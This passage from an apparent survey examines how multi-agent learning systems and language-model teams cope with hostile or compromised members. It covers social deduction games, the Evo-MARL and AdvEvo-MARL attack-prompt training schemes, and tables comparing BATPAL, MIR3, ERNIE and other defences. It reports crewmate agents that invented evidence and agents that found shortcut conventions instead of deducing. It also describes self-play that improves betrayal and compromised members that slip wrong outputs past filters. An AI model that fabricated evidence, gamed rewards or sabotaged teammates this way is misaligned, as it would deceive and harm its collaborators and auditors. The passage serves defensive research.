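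The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model won less than 20% of its games. The fully trained crewmates won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's rewards, and most of this improvement came from the listening loss rather than the speaking reward. The researchers then trained new impostors against the crewmates over several rounds. These impostors learned to accuse others in the crewmates' style and sometimes persuaded those who hadn't seen the murder, but the crewmates' win rate settled at 51–56%.

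When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes found shortcuts that required no deduction. In some runs, nobody but the impostor spoke, so the crew voted out the speaker. In others, the crew stayed in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These tricks won nearly every game at first, but they fail as soon as the impostor knows them. Sarkar and colleagues prevented them by freezing one crewmate's policy, so the others couldn't rely on everyone adopting the same convention.

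The speaking reward depends only on whether listeners come to suspect the right player, so a crewmate can earn as much by lying as by telling the truth. As a side effect, the trained crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the impostor. A deployed team that did this would be hard to audit, even if its accusations were usually correct.

### Language-model players in 2026

In the most recent results, trained language models are better at playing the traitor than at catching one. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that COS-PLAY, an agent built on a model with 8 billion parameters, won 27% of its Avalon games against GPT-5.4 on the loyal side and 64% as a spy. Its overall win rate was about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The paper attributes the imbalance to the game's structure, since loyal players must infer roles from sparse clues. But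 with perfect play and private messages, a loyal side that includes Merlin could win two thirds of five-player games, so the rules alone don't explain the imbalance, and playing the loyal side well is also harder to learn.

Results in Werewolf show a similar pattern. After a single pass through its training data, one variant of the agent in *CaM-Wolf* (2026) won 34% of games as a villager and 84% as a werewolf. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play every role against copies of itself, which raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. As a werewolf, the model learned to pose as a villager with a plausible role. Self-play can therefore make a model better at betraying a team as well as defending it, which matters if a designer plans to use the same model in a real team.

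Another approach is to group players' free-form statements into a limited set of strategies, such as accusing someone or bluffing, and train agents to choose among them. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) did this, and its agents had higher win rates on both sides than four earlier agents. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026) had blinded human judges compare complete Werewolf games from before and after training. The model being tested controlled all the loyal players, but the werewolves could not adapt to its new strategy because they were fixed opponents.

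### Compromised members and attack prompts

In a team of language models, one agent might plan a task, another carry it out and a third check the result. An outsider can attack the team with a prompt, for example by hiding instructions on a web page that a loyal agent might obey. A compromised member poses a different threat because its own policy is hostile. It can approve faulty code or slip in a wrong number without writing anything that looks like an attack, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions may miss it.

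*Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains all the working agents to resist attacks instead of adding a separate guard. Three agents work in a chain to analyse a problem, solve it and check the answer. In each training episode, the method picks one agent as the first victim and inserts attack prompts into its response and those of the agents after it. The team earns 1 for a safe final response and 0.5 more for a correct one, with penalties for unsafe or wrong responses. An evolutionary algorithm mutates and recombines the attack prompts, then keeps the ones that work best. This resembles ROMANCE's evolving archive of attackers, except that no attacker learns a policy.

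The table gives results for teams of two model sizes. The first three columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Team | JailBreakV | HarmBench | MultiJail | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 22.6 | 69 | 17 | 43 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, trained | 17.4 | 48 | 13 | 48 |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 51.7 | 76 | 43 | 57 |
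| 3 billion parameters, trained | 46.5 | 68 | 36 | 60 |

Training reduced the attack success rate in all six comparisons, by 21 percentage points in the best case and by 4 to 8 in the others. Teams also solved slightly more mathematics problems, but the test had only 100 problems, so these gains could easily be due to chance. The baselines are untrained models, so the results can't separate the effect of practising against attacks from the effect of extra training on safe and correct answers.

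JailBreakV and HarmBench come closest to testing a compromised member. In these tests, an agent outside the trained group has already given in to an attack, and three loyal agents decide in turn whether to agree with its response. Even after training, the smaller team produced a harmful response in 48% of these HarmBench cases. But the compromised agent only repeats what the attacker got it to say. It does not choose when to act, respond to its teammates' suspicions or try to make the team fail at its task.

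*AdvEvo-MARL* (Zong and colleagues, 2025) trains attackers against a whole team of agents, which learn to resist them while doing their tasks. These attackers can adapt as the team improves, whereas *Evo-MARL* has to find new prompts by trial and error.

### From the games to working teams

Players of these games know there is at least one traitor, and usually know how many. Most working teams have none, so agents trained on the games would be too suspicious, as EIR-MAPPO's agents might be. Suppose an agent is good enough to win the games, accusing 90% of traitors and 5% of loyal members. If 10 of 1,000 five-agent tasks included one traitor each, it would accuse nine traitors and about 250 loyal agents, so removing the agents it accused would mostly remove useful members.

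The games also reward quick accusations. In Mafia, waiting is risky because another villager dies every night. Brand studied a version without a detective in which villagers may pass instead of eliminating someone. Against one mafia member, they should pass only on the first day, and only if the number of players is even. With four players, for example, an immediate vote has a 25% chance of catching the mafia member. If the villagers pass, three players remain after the night and the chance rises to 33%. A working team, by contrast, can often wait for more evidence, repeat a doubtful step or ask another agent to check it.

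Evidence of sabotage is also clearer in the games. Only a spy can make an Avalon mission fail, but loyal language models often make mistakes. The smaller *Evo-MARL* team still got 52% of its mathematics problems wrong after training, so one wrong answer would be weak evidence.

Some of the training methods could carry over if designers changed the rewards. They could leave the traitor out of most training episodes and reduce the team's reward when it excludes a loyal member. Predicting hidden roles would still be useful practice, as long as "no traitor" was a possible answer, and a frozen partner would still discourage secret conventions. Designers could also reward agents for fixing errors instead of finding culprits. WaltzRL, a method from Zong and colleagues, rewards a critic only when its suggestions improve its partner's next response. A critic trained this way could limit the damage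 from a wrong answer without deciding whether the agent that gave it was hostile or mistaken. It would offer less protection if the critic itself were compromised.

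## What robustness costs in ordinary teamwork

Training against traitors can make a team worse at its normal work, for reasons that include excessive suspicion. Most real teams rarely contain a traitor, so even a small drop in nominal performance (the score when every member cooperates and works properly) can add up to more than the losses the defence prevents.

### The break-even chance of an attack

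Let $L$ be the reward that a robust team loses, compared with an ordinary team, when everyone is loyal. Let $G$ be the reward it saves when one member is hostile. If a hostile member appears in a share $p$ of episodes, the defence costs $(1-p)L$ per episode on average and saves $pG$. It pays when

$$pG > (1-p)L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even chance of an attack. A defence that lowers performance in ordinary teamwork is worth using only if it helps under attack and attacks are more likely than that. If it doesn't lower ordinary performance, any help under attack makes it worth using, however rare attacks are.

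In Kazari and Dán's foraging experiments without an attack, the plain MAPPO team scored 0.97. The team trained with Liu and colleagues' partial-control defence, in which the attacker acts half the time during training, scored 0.79, so $L = 0.18$. The break-even chance then depends on the attacker.

| Attacker | Plain MAPPO | Partial control | $G$ | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one partial control trained with | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 26% |
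| Unseen, stealthy | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 47% |
| Unseen, minimises reward | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 | Never pays |

Even against the attacker it trained with, the defence gives a net benefit only if more than about a quarter of episodes contain an attack. Designers also rarely know which attacker the team will face. If half the attacks came from the familiar attacker and half from the unseen one that minimises reward, $G$ would average 0.25 and the defence would break even when 42% of episodes contained an attack.

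The formula gives a point of reward equal weight in both situations. If a successful attack could cause robots to injure someone, a designer might count each point saved under attack ten times, which would lower the 26% to about 3.5%.

When attacks are rare, only a tiny loss in ordinary teamwork is acceptable. If 1% of episodes contain an attack, a defence with $G = 0.5$ is worthwhile only if $L$ is below about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or half a percentage point. Published tests can hardly detect a loss that small. In the StarCraft tests by Lee and colleagues, for example, ROMANCE's average win rate without an attack had a standard deviation of two percentage points across five training runs.

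### How robust teams score without an attacker

Kazari and Dán tested five methods on four tasks with no attacker present. The Foraging and Spread scores are normalised rewards, and the StarCraft scores are win rates.

| Task | Plain MAPPO | Partial control | RAP | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Spread | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
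| StarCraft, 2s3z | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Three of the four robust methods lost a lot of performance in foraging. Only RAP did in Spread, and the losses nearly disappeared in StarCraft. BATPAL lost no performance in any task.

StarCraft win rates may understate how much robust training harms ordinary teamwork. A team that wins more slowly, or with fewer survivors, still wins, and a plain team that wins almost every battle leaves little room for a difference to show. In battles without an attack on the harder map 1c3s5z, EIR-MAPPO and partial control each won 90%, while BATPAL won all of them.

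EIR-MAPPO scored 0.59 in Kazari and Dán's foraging task, whereas Li and colleagues found that it cooperated as well as plain MAPPO in a different foraging task. Li and colleagues used four agents and three food items on a 12 × 12 grid. Kazari and Dán used five agents and ten items on a 10 × 10 grid, which gave the agents more choices about where to meet. Normalisation also magnifies the gap. The normalised score falls by 39%, from 0.97 to 0.59, but the actual reward falls by only 18%, from 0.73 to 0.60. The break-even chance is the same on either scale because rescaling shrinks $L$ and $G$ by the same factor.

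The StarCraft tests by Lee and colleagues, which used QMIX instead of MAPPO, allow the same calculation for other methods. The table shows changes from plain QMIX in percentage points, averaged over six maps. A negative loss means the robust team did slightly better.

| Method | Loss without attack | Saved, ROMANCE's type of attacker | Break-even | Saved, Wolfpack | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
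| RARL | 6.2 | 8.3 | 43% | 13.1 | 32% |
| RAP | 4.0 | 11.9 | 25% | 19.1 | 17% |
| ROMANCE | 1.7 | 17.9 | 9% | 19.7 | 8% |
| ERNIE | −0.4 | 6.4 | Always pays | 11.1 | Always pays |
| WALL | −0.7 | 24.0 | Always pays | 54.0 | Always pays |

Among the four methods that train against attackers, those that preserved more performance under attack also lost less performance in ordinary teamwork. The opposite pattern would be more likely if robustness always came at the expense of teamwork.

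### Why robust teams lose reward

The simplest reason robust training can hurt ordinary teamwork is that agents refuse to rely on teammates. No agent in these foraging tasks can collect food alone, so an agent that hesitates to join a teammate at an item, in case the teammate walks away, wastes the time of both. A StarCraft unit can shoot an enemy without help, so distrust hurts its performance less. This may explain why the same methods lose much more performance in foraging than in StarCraft, although Kazari and Dán did not test the explanation.

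A team may also have to choose between plans it can't combine. Li and colleagues argue that it is hard for a policy optimised against the prior to balance the behaviour that suits loyal teammates with that suited to each possible traitor. For example, suppose four robots can surround a target, which earns 10 if all are loyal and 0 if one is a traitor, or approach it as a group, which earns 6 either way. The group approach earns more on average when the chance of a traitor is above $4/(4+6) = 40\%$. A team that trains with a traitor in half its episodes, and can't tell which ones, will therefore learn to stay together. If only 1% of real episodes contain a traitor, the team will earn an average of 6, when surrounding the target would have earned 9.9.

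Some of the loss comes from failed training runs. On 1c3s5z, RARL's win rate without an attack averaged 84% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Four runs at 99% and one at 24% would produce almost exactly these figures, so a single failed run may account for most of the loss. Every method in that comparison started from a QMIX team already trained for a million steps. Training from scratch against an attacker might have lowered win rates further.

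Poor training settings can also lower performance, and the loss can be mistaken for an effect of robust training. Li and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of 18 tasks. One combination, which included early stopping and a higher learning rate for the critic than for the actors, improved cooperative performance by an average of 53% for ordinary algorithms and 89% for robust ones. It also improved robustness by 35% and 66%, respectively. Comparisons that use default settings may therefore make robust methods look worse than they would with better settings, although a few very low starting scores can inflate average percentage gains.

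An agent that tries to identify traitors will sometimes suspect a loyal teammate. In the ten-round example, abandoning an honest partner at its first mistake cut the return from 95 to 84. The average loss is the rate of false alarms times the loss from each, so if an agent wrongly abandons a teammate in one episode out of 20 and loses half the reward each time, its nominal performance falls by 2.5%.

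Agents can do worse in ordinary teamwork when they have no beliefs about which teammates are hostile. When Kazari and Dán removed BATPAL's belief network, its score without an attack fell from 1.00 to 0.81 in Spread and from 0.98 to 0.96 on 2s3z. Presumably, a team that can't tell loyal teammates from hostile ones has to be careful with all of them.

### Penalising dependence on teammates

Some researchers leave attackers out of training and penalise the habits that make a team fragile. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* introduces a method of this kind, MIR3. Its agents train only with loyal teammates, and maximise

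$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and $I$ is mutual information, which IBAL measures between two groups of agents. MIR3 measures it between the agents' histories and actions, and it is zero if the agents behave the same way whatever they have seen. A misbehaving teammate affects the others through what they observe, so agents that react less to their observations are harder to mislead. MIR3 estimates an upper bound on the mutual information and subtracts it from the reward, so it works with any cooperative algorithm.

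For example, suppose the enemy is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a loyal teammate always goes to it. An agent can follow the teammate and earn 1, or charge straight ahead and earn 0.9 whatever the teammate does. Following has a mutual information of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and charging has none, so the agent will charge if $\lambda$ is above $0.1/0.69 \approx 0.14$. If a traitor always leads the agent the wrong way, following earns 0 and charging still earns 0.9. A penalty large enough to make the agent charge thus lowers its reward by 0.1 with a loyal teammate and raises it by 0.9 with a traitor, so it breaks even when the chance of a traitor is 10%. If charging also earned 1 with a loyal teammate, even a tiny penalty would make the agent independent without lowering its reward.

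The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this objective is a lower bound on the sum of the team's performance without an attack and its average performance under worst-case attacks, plus a bonus for acting randomly. This guarantee is weak because good performance without an attack can offset poor performance under one. In the one-door task, two agents that always push have zero mutual information and earn 1 together. They satisfy the bound even though either would earn nothing with a saboteur.

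The experimental results are stronger. On six StarCraft tasks, MIR3 resisted trained attackers better than M3DDPG, ROMAX, RoM-Q and ERNIE, and it cooperated about as well as the ordinary algorithms. The defending side had extra units in these tests because a single traitor would otherwise have made the battles unwinnable. In replays of 4m vs 3m, MADDPG agents followed the traitor forward without shooting and died, while MIR3 agents ignored it and concentrated their fire. Training MIR3 took 11% longer than training plain MADDPG and 17% longer than training plain QMIX.

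MIR3 also worked on ten small, real wheeled robots, which had to gather in one place in an arena two metres square using policies trained in a simulator. Plain MADDPG failed, and several robots malfunctioned. The other robust methods did better, but the adversary still drew away at least one robot. MIR3's robots gathered reliably and earned an average reward 14% higher than the best alternative.

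The penalty's effect is sensitive to $\lambda$. On 4m vs 3m, raising $\lambda$ to 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly improved ordinary teamwork, but at higher values both collapsed because the agents could no longer use their observations. The best setting was just below the point of collapse, and finding it required tests against attackers. The paper acknowledges that explicit worst-case training may work better when a task has only one or a few possible threats. It did not compare MIR3 with EIR-MAPPO or any method that trains against a population of attackers.

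### Smoother policies

ERNIE, from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, penalises abrupt reactions instead of all reactions. Its agents maximise

$$J(\pi) - \lambda \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} D\big(\pi_i(o_i + \delta),\, \pi_i(o_i)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two policies' choices of action. For each observation $o_i$, the algorithm looks for the small change $\delta$ that alters the agent's behaviour most, and the penalty grows with that alteration. To keep training stable, each update takes into account how the worst change will shift as the policy changes.

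The theory behind ERNIE includes an explicit price for smoothness. If rewards and transitions change gradually with the state, then for any $\kappa > 0$ there is a policy that satisfies both of these limits:

$$\text{loss in value} \leq \frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} \leq \frac{|A| \ln|A|\, L_Q}{\kappa}$$

Sensitivity is how fast the action probabilities change with the state, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $L_Q$ measures how sharply action values vary between states. Halving $\kappa$ halves the upper bound on the loss but doubles the upper bound on sensitivity. The actual trade-off may be milder than these bounds suggest.

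A second version, ERNIE-A, deals with hostile actions. It penalises the critic if changing the actions of up to $K$ agents would greatly change the team's estimated value:

$$\max_{\mathbf{a}'} \big(Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}')\big)^2$$

Changing one action at a time was enough in the experiments. The penalty discourages agents from relying on any one teammate, but sometimes one teammate does matter. In the one-door task, the correct value is 1 if both agents push and 0 if only one does, and the penalty pulls the two estimates together. According to the paper, smoothness trades some accuracy for robustness in tasks like this, where values change abruptly.

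In a traffic simulation with four junctions, an attacker changed the action of one random agent 3% or 5% of the time, and ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than two baselines. This is a much easier test than a teammate that is always adversarial. In other traffic tests with ten training runs per method, the best runs were equally good for every method, but ERNIE had fewer bad runs.

Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that ERNIE is a cheap but limited defence, since it saved much less than WALL did.

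### Is caution unavoidable?

Worst-case training inherently loses some performance in ordinary teamwork. A pure worst-case objective does not reward good results with loyal teammates, and Kazari and Dán argue that a single policy optimised for attacks will usually be suboptimal when everyone cooperates. Even agents that reason perfectly have to act before they have any evidence about their teammates. If an agent has only one chance to choose between pushing the heavy door and working alone, a belief network cannot help it. It must either work alone, which earns less than pushing the door with a loyal teammate, or push the door and risk earning nothing if its teammate is a traitor.

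But much of the measured caution may come from training against badly chosen attackers. A team that trains against the self-sabotaging adversaries described by Lauffer and colleagues becomes more cautious through training that could not have helped it. MARTA's penalty for each fault and regret-based objectives both reduce this unnecessary caution.

Agents may also be cautious because they lack information about their teammates. Savcı (2026) studies this in *Learning to Contest*, using a small game where six agents share a resource. At each step, every agent either claims a unit or yields. A lone claimant gets the whole unit, while several claimants waste a fraction $c$ and split the rest. If nobody claims the unit, it goes to the agent that has received least so far. A free-rider that always claims takes everything if the others always yield. If the others always claim too, the free-rider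 gets only a fair share, but with $c = 0.9$ the team wastes 90% of the resource, even when there is no free-rider.

Savcı's agents observe how often each of the others has claimed, and train against a growing collection of learned free-riders. They learned to take turns when everyone was fair and to contest the resource when someone was not. Without a free-rider, they wasted at most about 2% of the resource. A new free-rider, trained to exploit them, got 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share instead of six times. Inference is easy in this setting because everyone's claims are public and the free-rider tries to get the resource for itself, not to harm the team. The defence was weaker against a free-rider that kept claiming regardless of the response, especially when contesting was very wasteful.

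BATPAL's foraging results are the best evidence that a method can gain some robustness in a standard task without large losses in ordinary teamwork. BATPAL scored slightly higher than plain MAPPO without an attack and did better against all ten attackers in the test. The other three robust methods did lose performance without an attack, but too little practice with loyal teams was not the only cause, since BATPAL meets fully loyal teams less often in training than EIR-MAPPO does.

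However, against the attacker it had trained with, the partial-control team was more robust than BATPAL, scoring 0.68 to BATPAL's 0.38. A team that knew it was facing this attacker, and had trained against it, also scored 0.68. Kazari and Dán's results don't show whether a team without that knowledge could score 0.68 and still cooperate as well as BATPAL.

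## Performance against unseen and adaptive attackers

In foraging, the partial-control team did well against the attacker it had trained with, but did no better than plain MAPPO against an unseen attacker that minimised the team's reward. A robustness score therefore means little unless the experimenters explain how they obtained the attacker.

### Four kinds of test attacker

| Attacker | Where it comes from | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
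|---|---|---|---|
| Met in training | The defending team's own training | The team learned to handle this attacker | Whether it learned anything more general |
| Transferred | Training against a different team | The team copes with some behaviour it never practised | Whether this team has weaknesses of its own |
| Unseen, with another aim | Separate training with a different reward | The team can handle more than one kind of harm | How it would do against an attacker tailored to it |
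| Adaptive | Training from scratch against the finished, frozen team | This round of training found no serious weakness | Whether better training would find one |

The categories overlap, since transferred and adaptive attackers are also new to the defending team. A transferred attacker may fail only because it learned to exploit a behavior that the new team does not share. Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO against both transferred and adaptive attackers, and treated the adaptive ones as the hardest test.

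Researchers who build game-playing programs measure exploitability, which is how badly a policy does against its worst possible opponent. Computing it exactly requires going through every possible course of the game, which is not feasible for large games. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues instead train an approximate worst opponent using search and reinforcement learning. Their estimates converged to the exact value in small games. In large games, the opponents learned to exploit both weak and strong programs, including one built with AlphaZero, which learns board games by self-play.

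In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), researchers tested a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by freezing it and training a separate exploiter for each position in the bidding order. Researchers can test a team in the same way by training a separate attacker for each agent that could be compromised, because a healer and a front-line soldier can harm their team in different ways.

### How a weak attacker flatters a defence

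Let $V(\pi, \rho)$ be the return of a team with policy $\pi$ when an attacker follows policy $\rho$. If the experimenters try a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attackers, then

$$\min_{\rho \in \mathcal{A}} V(\pi, \rho) \;\geq\; \min_{\rho} V(\pi, \rho)$$

The experiment measures the left side, but the designer wants to know the right side. *Beyond Reasoning* similarly notes that a better exploiter than its own might find more to exploit.

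Comparisons between teams can also mislead, because the gap between a team's score against a trained attacker and its score against the worst possible attacker may differ from team to team. Suppose a plain team and a defended team would both score 0.1 against their worst attackers. Training finds the worst attack on the plain team, but for the defended team it settles on an attack that leaves a score of 0.5. The defence then seems to raise the worst-case score by 0.4 when it does not raise it at all. This could easily happen if the defence blocks the simple attacks that an attacker learns first but leaves the team open to a more complicated one. Giving both attackers the same amount of training does not solve the problem.

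A simple comparison between attackers can detect some of these failures. An adaptive attacker should do at least as much harm as any transferred attacker with the same powers, because it could have learned the same behaviour. If a transferred attacker does more harm, the adaptive one did not find the worst attack. Passing this check proves little, though, since all the attackers may have missed the same weakness.

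### Ten attackers on four tasks

Kazari and Dán ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They tested BATPAL, three other robust methods and plain MAPPO against ten attackers on four tasks, with each attacker controlling every team member in turn for 50 episodes. Four attackers came from BATPAL's training, one for each severity band. Three more came from the training of EIR-MAPPO, partial control and RAP, one from each. No team had trained against the remaining three. One of these minimises the team's reward, and the other two do the same while also trying to act normally, to different degrees.

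For each attacker, the researchers also trained a team that knew which attacker it faced. That team's score gives a rough idea of what was achievable. The table shows win rates against the three unseen attackers on the StarCraft map 2s3z.

| Unseen attacker | Plain MAPPO | Partial control | RAP | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL | Known attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises reward | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
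| Stealthy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| More stealthy | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Against the reward-minimising attacker, BATPAL won twice as often as the next best method and almost as often as the team that knew its attacker. Against the first stealthy attacker, it was still well ahead of the other methods but 31 points behind that team. RAP beat BATPAL by three points against the second stealthy attacker, but with 250 battles per result, that difference could easily be due to chance.

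The next table averages each team's results against the three unseen attackers. Foraging and Spread scores are normalised rewards.

| Task | Plain MAPPO | Partial control | RAP | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL | Known attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Spread | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
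| StarCraft, MMM | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

BATPAL came first on every task. RAP and EIR-MAPPO did slightly worse than plain MAPPO in foraging and clearly worse in Spread, so in these two tasks their training against attackers left teams more vulnerable to new attackers than teams trained with no defence. On the two StarCraft maps, every robust method helped.

### The claim of almost no regret

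Kazari and Dán conclude that BATPAL achieves "almost no-regret performance against various unseen attacks". They base this on the gap between BATPAL and the team that knew its attacker. Across the three unseen attackers and four tasks, BATPAL was ahead of that team or within four points of it in six of twelve cases, and 8 to 31 points behind in the other six. The claim therefore holds for only some combinations of attacker and task.

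The informed comparison team is also an imperfect benchmark, and Kazari and Dán acknowledge that it may not reach the true upper limit. BATPAL outscored it in two of the twelve cases, which could happen only by chance if the informed team had learned the best possible response. A better-trained comparison team would make BATPAL's regret larger.

On 2s3z, BATPAL fell further behind the informed team against its mildest training attackers than against its most severe ones. It won 66% and 55% of battles against the attackers from the two mildest bands, compared with 96% and 94% for the informed team. Against those from the two most severe bands, it was only 13 and 3 points behind. One might have expected the opposite, because the theory allows less regret for mild adversaries than for severe ones. Partial control and RAP both did better than BATPAL against the mildest attacker.

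### Whose attackers, and how strong

Four of the ten attackers were familiar to BATPAL, so any average over all ten favors it. On 2s3z, its average lead over the best other method was 29 points against its own attackers, 6 points against those from the other methods' training, and 26 points against the unseen ones. The 6-point lead probably understates its advantage, since each rival had trained with one of those three attackers. The 26-point lead is the fairest measure, and it shows that BATPAL's advantage does not depend on familiar opponents.

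The experiment also shows that some training attackers were weak. On 2s3z, RAP won 58% of battles against the attacker from its own training but 8% against BATPAL's most severe attacker. In the same comparison, EIR-MAPPO's win rate fell from 20% to 7%, and partial control's fell from 64% to 5%. Kazari and Dán suggest that the other methods' attackers got stuck in local solutions. Testing each method only against its own attacker would have made RAP and partial control look robust.

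The same weakness affects BATPAL. It won 70% of battles against the most severe attacker from its own training, but only 38% against the one from EIR-MAPPO's training, so its own training had left out a more damaging strategy. Every team faced the same ten attackers, so most or all of the defences were never tested against an adaptive one. An adaptive attacker trained against BATPAL should be able to reduce BATPAL's win rate to 38% or lower.

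Taking the worst result from all ten attackers gives a more cautious comparison.

| Task | Plain MAPPO | Partial control | RAP | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Spread | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

BATPAL again led on every task, though by only four points over RAP on MMM. It did not lead on 11m, an additional StarCraft map that Kazari and Dán tested with only the seven attackers from training. BATPAL's worst win rate there was 29%, against the attacker from EIR-MAPPO's training, while RAP's win rate was at least 40% against every attacker and EIR-MAPPO's was at least 39%.

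Kazari and Dán also tested published ROMANCE teams on 2s3z. The teams won 97% of battles without an attacker, 23% against BATPAL's mildest attacker, and 5 to 8% against the other six tested, including all three unseen ones. The researchers call the comparison unfair because ROMANCE trains against attackers with a limited budget of overrides, but the results do show that such training gives little protection against a permanently adversarial teammate. An attacker with a limited budget can also defeat a team by using that budget in a new way, as Wolfpack did.

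EIR-MAPPO's low scores are harder to reconcile with its original results, in which it came close to the maximum reward against adaptive attackers. With one traitor, the fight is three against three on 4m vs 3m but four against five on 2s3z, and win rates count a narrow defeat the same as any other loss. But the harder map can't explain the whole difference, because the informed team won 65% of its battles against the attacker from EIR-MAPPO's training, while EIR-MAPPO itself won 20%.

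### A large study of ordinary teams

Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether robustness to one kind of disturbance predicts robustness to another. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, an algorithm related to MAPPO for teams whose members differ. They used 18 tasks, changed one training setting at a time to produce 34 versions, and trained each version with five random seeds. They evaluated the results in 27 ways, for a total of $5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34 = 82{,}620$ experiments, which took about 230,000 GPU-hours.

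One of the 27 evaluations had no disturbance, and the other 26 tested 13 disturbances twice each. The first test measured how well the team worked during the disturbance, and the second measured how well it recovered afterwards. Six disturbances affected observations, six affected actions, and one changed the environment. Those affecting observations and actions ranged from random errors to learned attacks, and they targeted either one agent or all of them.

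Some teams performed well during a disruption but recovered poorly afterward, and others did the reverse. In one task, drones could not hold their positions during an attack on their observations, but they recovered once it ended. In another, drones reached their goal despite extra obstacles, but overshot it when they started the recovery test unusually close to it. This difference matters against attackers that strike only briefly, because the team has to recover from the attack as well as withstand it.

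The link between ordinary performance and robustness weakened almost linearly as disturbances did more damage. The study reports a correlation of 0.85 for this trend, which measures how closely the strength of the link followed the amount of damage, not how well ordinary performance predicts robustness.

The trend was least certain for disturbed actions, the category closest to a hostile teammate. The correlation was only 0.37, which could be due to chance. It was low because MADDPG teams resisted bad actions unusually well, and it rose to 0.69 when they were excluded. Li and colleagues attribute this resistance to the random noise MADDPG adds to actions throughout training, which keeps its agents from getting used to perfectly reliable teammates.

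**Carry-over between disturbances.** Robustness to one disturbance was more closely related to robustness to others of the same kind (bad actions, bad observations or a changed environment) than to robustness to other kinds. Disturbances to one agent and to all agents also formed separate groups. The researchers call these groups uncorrelated, but their statistical tests show only that correlations between groups differed from those within them. They suggest that this explains why M3DDPG's training, in which every other agent misbehaves slightly, fails to prepare a team for one agent that misbehaves badly.

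They also cite EIR-MAPPO as a method that resists bad actions but remains vulnerable to bad observations. This conflicts with the original EIR-MAPPO paper, which reported that the method stayed robust to noisy observations. A designer who expects both bad actions and bad observations should test for both.

**Training settings.** The table lists the settings with the clearest average effects on ordinary performance, robustness and recovery.

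| Setting | What it does | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the best version found during training | Helped |
| Faster critic | Gives the critic a higher learning rate than the actors | Helped |
| Leaky ReLU | Lets a small part of negative inputs through each network unit | Helped |
| More exploration | Rewards MAPPO and HAPPO agents for acting more randomly | Helped |
| Generalised advantage estimation | Blends advantage estimates over several time steps | Hurt |
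| PopArt | Rescales the critic's targets as returns change | Hurt |
| Shared network | Gives all agents the same policy network | Hurt, except for similar agents |

These results are averages, and some reversed in particular tasks. On the StarCraft map 3m, average return fell from 18.6 to 11.6 when agents stopped sharing a network. Generalised advantage estimation and PopArt greatly improved the performance of simulated robots with many joints. When the researchers combined several settings, early stopping and a faster critic remained useful, but Leaky ReLU did not.

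Early stopping improved robustness by 14% on average and ordinary performance by 3%. However, the stopping rule chose the version with the highest combined score for ordinary performance, robustness and recovery, and the study used the same scores to measure the improvement. Some of the gain may therefore come from picking versions that happened to do well in those tests. A designer would need to test the chosen version against attackers that weren't used to choose it to find out whether it is more robust.

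The study provides little evidence about methods designed for robustness, because ERNIE was the only one it included. But better settings made ordinary teams more robust too, so researchers who compare a carefully tuned defence with a baseline on default settings could mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of the defence.

### Limited-access attacks and systematic testing

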